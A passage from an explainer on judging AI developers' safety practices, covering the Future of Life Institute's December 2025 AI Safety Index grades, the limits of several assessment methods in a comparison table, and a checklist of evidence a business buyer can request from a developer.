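The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* assesses more than companies' written frameworks. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on eight companies from public sources and a questionnaire, organised it into 35 indicators in six areas, and asked a panel of independent experts to grade the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

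Google DeepMind told the Guardian in July 2025 that earlier ratings from both organisations did not take all of its safety efforts into account. This is probably true, because raters who depend on public evidence will miss private work. But a company can fix that by publishing more, or by letting an outsider confirm what it has to keep secret. The institute is also not a neutral party, because it campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, although it leaves the grading to the panel.

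Both sets of scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI's new framework in May. They are more useful for finding weak points in a framework than for choosing between two companies whose scores differ by a few points.

| Method | What it judges | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether a firm has a management system and follows it | Lax limits, weak tests, products outside the scope |
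| Outside model evaluation | What one version of a model or system does under test | Later versions, and whether the firm acts on the result |
| SaferAI's rating | The content of a published safety framework | Whether staff follow the framework |
| *AI Safety Index* | Public and volunteered evidence on a firm's safety work | Private failures, as well as private good work |

### What to ask a developer for

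A buyer with some bargaining power can combine these methods. A business considering the invented assistant could ask for the following, and a developer that has done the work should be able to answer within a week or two:

- The certificate's scope and the statement of applicability. The assistant should be within the scope, along with the lookup code.
- The findings of the last external audit, with their grades and what the developer changed in response.
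- The limit for each serious harm, the date on which the developer set it, and the name of the person who approved it.
- Test results for the version on sale, including the number of tests. "No leaks" in 300 conversations and in 30,000 are very different results.
- Last year's incidents and how the developer discovered each one. If there were none, it should explain how it looked.
- A report from an outside tester, or permission for the buyer to run its own tests with fake customer records.
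- An example of a release that the developer delayed or cancelled because of a risk.
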